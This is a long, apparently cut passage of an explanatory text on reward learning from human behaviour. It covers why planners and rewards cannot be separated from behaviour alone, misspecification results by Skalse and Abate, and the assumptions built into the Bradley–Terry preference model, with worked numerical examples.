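A cautious learner cannot find a policy that does reasonably well whichever pair is true. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible, because whatever a policy gains under a reward, it loses under the negated reward. If the woman likes the park, walking back and forth has a return of about 5.3 out of a possible 10, so its regret is about 4.7. If she dislikes the park just as much, the best policy is to stay at home, and the same walk has a regret of about 5.3. For any policy the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

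A learner that works with probabilities has the same problem. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, it has to add up over all planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid p, R)\, P(p).$$

The first factor is 1 for compatible pairs and 0 for the rest. Everything else depends on $P(p)$, the probability the learner assigns to each planner before observing any behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

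### Why simplicity does not help

Most of the pairs in the table look contrived, so one might tell the learner to prefer the simplest pair. Preferring simplicity often works in other problems. For example, infinitely many curves pass through a set of points, but a scientist still has good reason to draw a smooth one.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, in the second, third and fourth rows of the table. For example, the program for the second row needs only the policy, an instruction to give a reward of 1 to the action the policy picks, and a search for the action with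 the highest reward. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest compatible pair.

The constant depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single symbol "0", so the theorem applies only to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as negating a function or searching for a maximum.

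Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they argue for this only informally. Their main reason is that the true pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. The true pair would have to specify the size of this effect for every product and person, and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Subjects whom Slovic and Tversky asked about a well-known puzzle in decision theory disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

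This shows that the true pair is complex, but the human policy is very complex too. The shortest program that generates human behaviour might well use goals and imperfect methods of pursuing them, since that seems to be roughly how people work. In that case the true pair would be about as simple as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would have no advantage. Details about bias make the true pair longer only if no short program can compute them from the policy. No one has found such a program so far, which is some evidence that none exists, but not proof.

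The last row of the table does not depend on the conjecture. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes two minus signs, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity whatever the true pair is. A simplicity rule might favour one of them by a few bits, but which one depends on the language. Control engineers minimize costs where other people maximize rewards, and neither convention is simpler. The two pairs also imply the same behaviour, so a learner that starts by giving them equal probability will still do so after any amount of data.

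Developers use *regularization*, penalties during training that favour simpler models, rather than computing Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible in general. Rohin Shah, introducing a post by Armstrong on the same result, warns that the proof does not clearly extend to regularization, though he takes the proof as a sign that regularization would fail too.

### Why more environments do not help

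When the learner knows the planner, watching the person in other environments can reduce the ambiguity, as with Amin and Singh's lottery tickets. Suppose the learner infers from her choices of ticket that the park is worth 1 to her, the café 0.8 and home 0. A woman who tries to get as little value as possible, and for whom the three are worth −1, −0.8 and 0, would make the same choices. A learner who doesn't know the planner can therefore work out that the café is 80% of the way from home to the park in value, but no number of tickets will reveal whether she is trying to get more value or less. The other degenerate pairs also remain compatible with her behaviour, because one can treat her behaviour in all environments as a single large policy, and the constructions in the table work for that policy too.

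Even a complete description of a person's inner workings does not determine what that person values. Armstrong imagines a machine whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch acts as coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys.

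The original version of the post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, allows that the wiring of a real brain might reveal more about values than behaviour does. Two brains with the same policy can work differently inside, and one might contain something that looks like a goal. But a neuroscientist would first have to decide what in a brain counts as a goal, which again requires an assumption.

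### The assumptions people make about each other

People regularly judge what others want, and often agree, apparently without knowing exactly how values produce behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share *normative assumptions*. By this they mean beliefs, which people could not have learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. If so, a developer might be able to supply the missing assumptions by copying the ones people already use.

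In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes a good and a bad way this could turn out. In the good case, a developer labels a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The labels give the program a rough idea of what a preference is, so it can make sense of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels and learn the rest from them.

Preferences and biases may be too entangled for a few labels to separate them. On one view, anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and much less like other biases such as hindsight bias. A program that can't tell preferences from biases would treat a psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict. It could predict that a psychologist would write "anchoring is a bias" without using the sentence as information about anchoring.

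The shared assumptions may be no easier to find than the preferences. They too are part of how people think, and a program that tried to infer them from behaviour would face the same ambiguity. A language model may predict very accurately which choices people would call irrational. A developer who then treats those predictions as correct judgements of what is irrational has adopted the public's normative assumptions. Doing so may be sensible, but the reason for it does not come from the data.

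In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, someone may approve of saving money but never save any. If her approval and her actions express the same preferences, the difference between them must come from bias. The comparison would probably reduce the number of labels a developer needs, but the developer would still have to assume that approval and action express the same preferences, and also assume which of them is more biased.

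### Modelling particular biases

Another response is to put known biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues do this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k = 1$, \$110 tomorrow is worth only \$55 today, so a person offered \$100 now takes it instead. But \$100 after 30 days is worth \$3.23 and \$110 after 31 days is worth \$3.44, so she prefers to wait for the \$110. Once the 30 days have passed, she will prefer the \$100.

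Their simulated agents walk around a small town looking for lunch. A *naive* agent does not foresee its change of mind. It sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* agent expects the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The learner considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, and calculates how probable each is given the path the agent took.

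In one test, the agent ate donuts on two days out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The learner put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A learner whose model left out hyperbolic discounting concluded that the agent preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, which is within the 7-point margin of error of an even split. In another experiment, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for the two routes, though they had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café.

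The learner cannot always find a single explanation for an agent's behaviour. An agent that takes the long route might be avoiding donuts, or it might have been heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed. People who saw the route offered both explanations.

These experiments test whether a program draws the same conclusions as people, so they are evidence that it shares people's normative assumptions, not that those assumptions are true. The largest assumption is in the formula for random error. The constant that plays the role of $\beta$ ranges from zero, for an agent that chooses at random, to infinity, for one that never errs. From the start, Evans and colleagues exclude negative values, which would describe an agent that tends to pick what it likes least.

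### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, and a wrong guess about which one explains a behaviour can be worse than no guess. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who expects to finish a paper in two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that wrongly attributes this to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

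They therefore tried to learn the planner itself. Since data alone cannot determine it, they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated agent in small grid worlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting. They simulated each kind with and without Boltzmann noise. The planner was a neural network. In the version with known rewards, it learned from 7,000 policies whose rewards it was given, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The researchers measured how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by acting on the inferred reward.

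Networks that learned the agents' biases did better than networks that assumed the wrong model. On average, a network that assumed optimal agents earned 67% of the possible reward, and one that assumed Boltzmann-rational agents earned 80%. Of the learning networks, the one that learned the planner from known rewards earned 90%, and the one that relied on agents being close to optimal earned roughly 85%.

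But the network is only an approximate planner. For optimal agents, an exact planning calculation earned 98%, while the network with known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation loses more than the learned biases gain. Their figures for the other agents support this less clearly, since the exact calculation earned less than 9% for agents with plain Boltzmann noise and 72% on average.

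Without known rewards or the assumption that the agents were close to optimal, the networks' average earnings fell to between −4% and 3%, about what one would expect if the inferred rewards were unrelated to the real ones. Yet one of these networks predicted the optimal agent's moves in new grids better than any other learner, with 72% accuracy against 62% for the network that had known rewards. A developer who chose a learner by its predictions would therefore have picked one that had learned almost nothing about the agent's rewards.

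The researchers did all of this in simulation, where they knew every reward because they had written it. With real people, a developer would have to find tasks in which the person's goal is beyond dispute. A chess player presumably wants to win, but her mistakes at chess may have little to do with her mistakes about her health. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

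### Rational people who are unsure what they want

Even perfect rationality would not remove the problem entirely, because a rational person may be uncertain about her own values. Suppose Alice thinks an animal's suffering is equally likely to matter as much as a person's or not at all, while Bob is sure that it matters half as much. Both will let one person suffer to spare more than two animals the same suffering, but not to spare fewer than two, so they make the same choices.

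An assistant that discovered a decisive argument about animals should treat Alice and Bob differently, because Alice would want it to act on the argument, while Bob has already made up his mind.

This problem is milder than an unknown planner. Unlike Bob, Alice has a reason to read philosophy and would change her behaviour if someone gave her the argument. A learner that knew their whole policies, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's setting, could tell them apart. In practice the decisive argument may not exist yet, in which case the learner cannot observe the difference.

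### Attention and defaults in comparisons

When evaluators compare two chatbot responses, the planner is whatever happens between reading them and clicking on one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that only the difference in reward matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two other influences. The log-odds $\ell$ of choosing response A over response B are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

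where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the evaluator would see after careful thought. The number $\beta$ measures *attention*, or how strongly that difference affects the choice, and it can vary from one comparison to the next. The *default* $\eta$ is a leaning that has nothing to do with the reward, for instance toward the longer response or the one on the left.

Suppose evaluators choose A 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2. This fits a reward difference of 2 with attention of 1 and no default. A difference of 1 fits equally well if attention is 2. So does a difference of −1 with attention of 1 and a default of 3. In that case, B is the better response and evaluators choose A out of habit.

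Xing proves that this holds in general. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. If one rules out defaults, one can tell from the data which response in each pair is better, but not by how much, because a larger difference with less attention gives the same log-odds. More labels only make the estimate of $\eta + \beta\Delta$ more precise.

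An even split among evaluators may therefore mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw they rarely notice. A reward model trained in the usual way will treat both cases as a tie.

If attention is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, the ambiguity disappears and the learned reward is the true one multiplied by a constant. If attention varies, the usual method can get the order wrong even when most evaluators prefer the better response in every pair. For example, three responses A, B and C might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with attention of 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. The log-odds are then 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so a majority prefers the better response each time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0, so a policy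 trained on it would choose B.

Data can sometimes reveal unequal attention. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for A over C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C, but in this example the first is 0.4 and the sum is 2.4. Xing looked for such discrepancies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and found more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and it could also come from pooling different voters and prompts. The check also can't detect a fixed bonus that evaluators give to a familiar format, because the log-odds still add up. The bonus then becomes part of the learned reward.

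Xing recommends separating attention from reward by recording how long evaluators take and using assistance that helps them notice what matters. The evidence on timing comes from an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

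In that experiment the researchers knew the true angles, so they could work out what a slow response meant. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for chatbot responses. An evaluator may take a long time because the responses are equally good or because she is checking a difficult proof, and she may answer quickly because the choice is obvious or because she didn't read to the end. So learning from response times also requires knowing in advance how they depend on reward and attention.

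### The part that no observation can test

Observed behaviour can contradict an assumed planner if we also restrict the reward. If a person chooses the café over the park, the park over home and home over the café, she is not optimizing any fixed ranking of the three. But she could still be choosing optimally if her reward depends on which options are available. Her choices therefore rule out the combination of an optimal planner and a fixed ranking, but they don't show which assumption is wrong.

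No observation of behaviour can test how a person's policy divides into what she wants and how she falls short of it. Observation can't even show whether she wants a goal or its opposite, because someone who pursues the goal behaves the same way as someone who wants the opposite and perfectly avoids it.

The extreme cases are easy to exclude by assumption, because nobody seriously believes that people want the reverse of everything they pursue. A smoker who says she wants to quit is a harder case. She may prefer smoking and feel obliged to say otherwise, or she may want to quit and fail every day. Reasonable people disagree about such cases, and each view corresponds to a different planner. A theorem that assumes one of these planners therefore settles which view is right before the learner has seen any data.

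## How wrong the assumed link may be

Behaviour alone cannot reveal the planner, so a developer has to assume one and accept that it is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 comparison by Orsini and colleagues in which human data differed observably from data generated under the standard models. It is therefore useful to know which errors in the assumption do no harm.

### A definition of robustness

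Skalse and Abate (2023) made this question precise in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner assumes that a person behaves according to a model $f$, but she actually behaves according to a different model, $g$. If her true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees the behaviour $g(R^*)$. It then infers a reward $R_H$ that would produce this behaviour under $f$, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$.

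One first has to decide how close $R_H$ must be to $R^*$. It might need to have the same policy ordering, or only the same optimal policies. For either standard, $f$ is *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent by the chosen standard.
2. Every behaviour that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can also produce, from some reward. Otherwise the learner may see something its model calls impossible, and what happens next depends on the algorithm.
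3. The learner would find an equivalent reward if $f$ were true.
4. The two models are different.

The first condition matters most because it means the learner ends up with an acceptable reward whatever the person wants. The third excludes flukes in which the person's real behaviour happens to avoid exactly the cases where $f$ does not distinguish between rewards.

Skalse and Abate show from these conditions that, if $f$ meets the third, it is robust to $g$ exactly when a person with reward $R$ always behaves as $f$ predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. An error in the model is therefore harmless only if the learner can't distinguish it from a harmless change in the reward. One can find these errors by listing the changes to a reward that don't matter and working out how each would change the behaviour the model predicts.

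### Errors that do no harm

A learner that assumes perfect optimality can infer the wrong reward if the person departs from optimality at all. Rewards with the same optimal policies lead to the same optimal actions, so the learner takes any other action as evidence of a reward with different optimal policies. If the woman ever goes to the café by mistake when the park is better, the learner has to conclude that the café is at least as good.

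Boltzmann-rational behaviour also depends on the scale of the reward, which has no effect on how the reward ranks policies. Doubling $\beta$ changes a person's choices just as doubling her reward would, so a learner that assumes half the true $\beta$ infers a reward twice as large and still ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong $\beta$ is the only error that preserves the ranking. The person must still be Boltzmann-rational, with a $\beta$ that is the same in every situation she faces, though it may differ between people and even depend on what the person wants. The same result holds for maximum causal entropy, with the weight on its randomness bonus in place of $\beta$.

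*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss from such an error under the maximum causal entropy model. A demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes acts as if her reward were scaled by a constant. Her behaviour then falls short of what the learner would consider best by an amount at most proportional to the square of the relative mismatch, so the bound for a 10% mismatch is a quarter of the bound for a 20% mismatch.

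A developer who needs only the optimal policies can tolerate much more error in the assumed link. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find those policies if and only if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any worse one (and takes tied best actions equally often). The result also requires her to take every action sometimes, but most sensible algorithms would treat an action she never takes as a rare one. How she spreads her mistakes over the other actions otherwise makes no difference.

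"In every situation" is still a strong requirement. The smoker who wants to quit violates it every day, as does a shopper who usually picks the worse of two products because its packaging is nicer. Someone who follows maximum causal entropy can also violate it by favouring a slightly worse road because it keeps more options open, so the two noisy models are not interchangeable.

Scale has a special role beyond these two formulas. Suppose that behaviour changed continuously with the reward but did not depend on its scale. Shrinking any reward toward zero would then leave behaviour unchanged, so every reward would produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero. In any continuous model where the reward affects behaviour, scale must therefore matter for at least some rewards, which makes errors that resemble a change of scale the natural candidates for harmless ones.

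### Uneven care

People take more care over some choices than others, so a single $\beta$ is a strong assumption. Suppose that every month the woman chooses between two coffees and between two savings accounts. She knows a lot about coffee and finds savings accounts confusing.

| | Coffee | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| How often she picks the better option | 88% | 73% |
| Log-odds of picking it | 2 | 1 |
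| Her actual $\beta$ | 4 | 0.5 |
| True gain from the better option | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gain inferred with $\beta = 1$ for both | 2 | 1 |

The learner identifies the better coffee and the better account, so it will choose correctly if its job is to make both choices for her.

But the learner estimates that the better coffee is worth twice as much to her as the better account, when it is worth a quarter as much, so the estimated trade-off is wrong by a factor of eight. Assuming a different $\beta$ would not help, because that would multiply both estimated gains by the same number. An assistant with time to improve only one of the two choices would pick the coffee, and she would gain 0.5 instead of 2.

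This is the difference between the two results for Boltzmann rationality. She picks the better option most often in both cases, so the learner gets the optimal policies right, but her $\beta$ varies, so the learner gets the ranking of the other policies wrong. The learned reward is about 0.42 from the true one on the STARC scale, where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the reverse.

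The error can also go the other way. If she were careful about savings and careless about coffee, with the two values of $\beta$ swapped, the log-odds would be 0.25 for coffee and 8 for savings. The learner would then estimate that the account matters 32 times as much as the coffee, when the true ratio is 4. So one would need to know how much more care people take over important things, not just that they take more.

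### Small errors in behaviour

So far the learned reward has had to be exactly equivalent to the true one, but it would often be enough for a nearly correct model to lead to a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate therefore also define robustness with distances. Under this definition, a model counts as robust if the learned reward is within a STARC distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one whenever the person's policy is within some distance $\delta$ of the model's prediction.

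They prove that it does if and only if rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart always lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart. If two very different rewards lead to almost the same behaviour, a small deviation is enough for the learner to mistake one for the other. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any $\delta$ above 0, so even an arbitrarily small permitted deviation can make the learner mistake some reward for its opposite.

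For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and a woman values an afternoon in the park 0.01 more than one at home. She goes to the park 50.25% of the time. If she valued it 0.01 less, she would go 49.75% of the time. The two rewards are as far apart as possible on the STARC scale, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. A slight habit or chance could reverse the conclusion, since the standard error after 10,000 observations is also half a percentage point.

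This example may seem unfair, because she hardly cares where she goes and a wrong choice loses her only 0.01. That doesn't affect the STARC distance, which measures losses as a share of what is at stake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have and learning algorithms are unlikely to produce.

However, a reward that the learner estimates as close to zero may not be small to the person. If the woman found savings accounts so confusing that her $\beta$ was 0.005, a gain of 2 would also produce log-odds of 0.01. Many people probably choose insurance, pensions and medical treatment almost at random, though the stakes are high.

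Requiring every reward to have some minimum size does not help either. Skalse and Abate show that adding the same large potential shaping to a tiny reward and its opposite can make both as large as one likes. The two resulting rewards still rank policies in opposite ways and produce almost the same behaviour.

A minimum would have to apply to what remains of the reward after removing shaping and redistribution, and there would have to be a maximum as well. If the park, the café and home are worth 20, 10 and 0, the woman almost always goes to the park. Swapping the values of the café and home changes each choice probability by less than 0.01 percentage points, though the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.5. With both limits in place, a small enough error in the predicted behaviour leads to only a small error in the reward. But a developer who relies on these limits assumes that people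 are neither close to indifferent nor close to perfectly consistent.

### A wrong discount or a wrong picture of the situation

The learner also has to assume a discount factor and a transition function. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is wrong by any amount, no guarantee can keep the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one below 0.5. For the discount factor, the proof requires that actions affect what happens next. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardized rewards, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. The result covers all three standard models and any other model in which shaping or redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged.

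The proof builds on the transfer results, in which the same behaviour fits two rewards that are a distance of 1 apart. Any learned reward is therefore at least 0.5 from one of them.

Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising, because researchers tend to pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often cannot work out afterwards which one produced a given policy.

The extreme cases, like the earlier waiting example, involve large payments that cancel out, but a wrong discount factor also distorts estimates of ordinary rewards. Suppose a person gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, while the learner assumes 0.95. The learner then undervalues a benefit one year away by about 5%. For better health in 30 years, it mistakes the person's impatience for a lack of interest in being healthy, and its estimate is only a fifth of the true value, because $0.9^{30}$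 is about 0.042 and $0.95^{30}$ is about 0.215.

A wrong transition function can be just as misleading. Suppose the park is worth 1 to the woman and home is worth 0. She is indifferent between the café and a bus that gets her to the park nine times out of ten and otherwise brings her home, so the café is worth 0.9. A learner whose model has the bus reaching the park only half the time will infer that the café is worth 0.5.

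The learner may be wrong because the person knew something that is missing from the data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an expert's decisions can look poor in a medical record even when they were close to the best possible given what she knew. For example, a patient may have told a doctor about an allergic reaction that is missing from the file. If the doctor then withholds the usual drug, a learner with only the file may conclude that she puts little weight on curing the patient. Benac and colleagues compute the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. This shows how much missing information it would take to explain an apparent mistake, but not whether any was missing.

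The learner may also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, and Skalse and Abate describe it as catastrophic in some cases. For example, if the park was closed all month but the learner thinks it was open, the learner will see that a woman never chose the park and conclude that she dislikes it, even if it is her favourite place.

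### How much depends on the worst case

All these impossibility results, like those about transfer, concern worst cases. A defender of reward learning could reply that people don't have such strange rewards, or that a sensible algorithm would not select them.

Skalse and Abate consider both replies. When the error is in the discount factor or the dynamics, assuming only that the true reward is an ordinary one does not help, because every true reward has a counterpart that fits the same behaviour and is very different after the change. Assuming only that the algorithm favours sensible rewards does not help much either. If two rewards a distance of 1 apart fit the same data, the algorithm cannot use the data to determine which is true, and any reward it chooses will be at least 0.5 from one of them.

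As with transfer, the two replies can work together if the true reward belongs to some restricted class and the learner keeps to it. For example, when rewards depend only on the state and the action, no two of them differ by redistribution alone, so the argument about wrong dynamics fails. When only one transition carries any reward, no two rewards differ by shaping alone, so the argument about wrong discounting fails too. Even if the true reward is in the class with a probability of only 95%, a guarantee for that class holds with at least that probability, provided the learner picks from the class whenever it can.

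Restricting the class of rewards can keep a small mistake from causing an enormous one, but some error remains. In the bus example, the values of the park and home are fixed in advance, which rules out exotic rewards. The learner still misvalues the café, but only by as much as it is wrong about the bus. If it assumes the bus reaches the park 85% of the time, it will value the café at 0.85 instead of 0.9. Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter standard. Even within a restricted class, a Boltzmann learner gets that ranking exactly right only if its mistake about the dynamics has the same effect as a change in $\beta$.

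Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an adversary can construct a small bias in behaviour that leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes the finding as showing that, for continuous actions such as the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also give conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so that better psychology would steadily lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

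The main condition is *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the fit to the data must worsen at some minimum rate as one moves away from the best-fitting reward. Suppose a learner is estimating how much a commuter values a minute of free time, and habit shifts her log-odds of choosing one route over another by 0.1. If the routes differ by ten minutes, the estimate is off by 0.01 per minute (with $\beta = 1$). If they differ by a hundredth of a minute, it is off by 10 per minute. The condition matters because, when options are nearly identical, very different values fit almost equally well, so a small bias determines which one fits best.

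Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the work of Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward by ordinary distance, which does not correspond to differences in how rewards rank policies. They assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. They also leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical cases.

The second and third objections are connected. Shaping a reward leaves the fit unchanged, so strong log-concavity fails for any learner that considers every possible reward function. It can hold for a learner that considers only weighted sums of a few features and sees choices in which all of those features vary. The positive result therefore depends on the same kind of restriction that weakens the negative results. A developer can use the data and the assumed model to compute how sharply the fit falls off, but this does not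 show whether the person's real values belong to the restricted class.

### Experiments with wrong models

Experiments are needed to show how much damage a typical error does, because worst-case proofs don't show this. Hong and colleagues tested their theory on discrete and continuous control tasks, with both simulated and human data, and report that the results support it.

*Human irrationality* compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that assume Boltzmann rationality by default. In both randomly generated environments and a driving simulation, the wrong default made the learners' inferences much worse. In one driving example, a short-sighted driver's behaviour misleads a learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational.

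The same experiments also give some reason for optimism. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that allowed for short-sightedness also did better, even when it assumed the wrong form.

An approximately correct model of how a person plans can help a learner a great deal, because the learner can use it to decide which behaviour to ignore. Suppose a woman plans only two hours ahead, so she never sets out for a beautiful lake four hours' walk away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the lake isn't worth the walk to her. A learner that assumes she plans three hours ahead is also wrong, but it correctly places the lake beyond her planning horizon, so it infers nothing about whether she values the lake.

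These results are consistent with the theorems, because a learner can do much better than the default on average and still have no guarantee about any particular person. But the researchers chose the irrationality themselves, so they knew which type was right.

### What a developer could measure

A developer can measure how far people depart from an assumed model on tasks where the reward is already known. For example, if people choose between cash prizes of known size, dividing the log-odds of their choices by the difference in payout gives an estimate of $\beta$. Repeating this for several kinds of task would show whether $\beta$ varies as much as it does between coffee and savings. Programming problems with automatic tests, or mathematics problems with known answers, could show whether evaluators choose the better response more often than not. A Boltzmann learner needs them to do so in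 order to find the optimal policies.

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a model on examples of behaviour with known rewards to predict the rewards behind new behaviour, so nobody has to write down a behavioural model. Its guarantee for biased behaviour in general assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples, with the same link between reward and behaviour.

A developer who measures $\beta$ on mathematics problems and then uses it for medical advice makes the same assumption. To check it, the developer would need to know how good the medical advice is, which is what they were using the evaluators' judgements to find out.

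## The Bradley–Terry assumption in preference comparisons

Developers who train chatbots on comparisons nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model. Its formula combines several assumptions about evaluators, any of which can fail while the others hold.

### The assumptions inside the formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, which it uses in every comparison involving that response. A hundred responses to one prompt make 4,950 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate. The model has to produce all 4,950 rates from 100 scores, only 99 of which are free because the zero point is arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that the model therefore uses few parameters but is limited in the preferences it can express.

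Choices must also depend only on the difference in reward between the two responses. If that difference is the same, an evaluator has to be as good at telling apart two brilliant essays as two terrible ones, whether or not the essays resemble each other. Uneven attention and a habit of picking the longer response both break this assumption.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a logistic curve converts the difference between two options' scores into a probability. An older alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The two models give similar predictions for close contests. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A beats C 88% of the time under the logistic curve and 89% under the normal curve. But if both rates are 99%, C beats A about once in 9,800 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 600,000 under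 the normal curve.

The choice of curve can change which response looks best. Suppose the only comparisons show that B beats D 99% of the time, D beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 99.999% of the time. The logistic curve puts A 11.5 above C and B only 9.2 above C. The normal curve puts A 4.3 above C and B 4.7 above C, so B looks better. A wrong curve does less harm when evaluators compare all pairs equally often, because the fitted model then ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, and a response with a higher true score wins more often under any increasing curve.

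Finally, the labels must be independent. Suppose 100 evaluators label 100 comparisons each, and the errors in any two labels from the same evaluator have a correlation of 0.05. By the standard formula for clustered surveys, the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. This kind of dependence mostly makes the estimate converge more slowly than a theorem states, without changing what it converges to. According to Fang and colleagues, the usual analysis also presumes that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to how good they are.

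### Luce's choice axiom

A principled argument for the logistic curve starts from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom says that how often a person picks one option relative to another does not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples can go to the park, go to the café or stay at home, and she goes to the park three times as often as the café. If she can no longer stay at home, the ratio must still be three to one. A person who obeys the axiom and never rules an option out entirely chooses as if each option had a positive number, its strength, and her probability of picking it were proportional to that number. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward is the logarithm of the strength.

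The axiom rules out some sensible behaviour. In a standard counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If she doesn't care about colour, she will presumably still drive half the time and take each kind of bus a quarter of the time. But the axiom requires her to keep driving as often as she takes a red bus, so she would have to drive only a third of the time and take each kind of bus a third of the time. The same problem arises if evaluators pick the best of three responses and two are nearly identical.

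The Bradley–Terry model can mispredict preferences between near-duplicates even when evaluators see only two responses at a time. Suppose A and A′ are the same answer except for a spelling mistake in A′, while C takes a completely different approach. Evaluators might prefer A to C 52% of the time and C to A′ 51% of the time, because opinions on the two approaches are divided. From these rates, the model predicts that evaluators will prefer A to A′ 53% of the time, but almost everyone will prefer the version without the mistake.

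The formula also follows from the economists' model of choice, in which each option's reward includes an independent random component with an extreme-value distribution. The components for A and A′ are not independent. If an evaluator happens to like the approach, she likes it in both, so the component cancels and her comparison depends only on the spelling mistake.

Fang and colleagues report a different argument for the model. Among all tables of pairwise win rates that match a given average win rate for each item, the Bradley–Terry table has the most entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. They compare its role to that of the normal distribution. The argument makes Bradley–Terry a reasonable default for someone who knows only the averages, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

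### Checking three responses at a time

Xing's check of Chatbot Arena votes relied on the fact that log-odds add up under Bradley–Terry. With $\ell(A,B)$ for the log-odds of choosing A over B, any three responses must satisfy

$$\ell(A,B) + \ell(B,C) + \ell(C,A) = 0.$$

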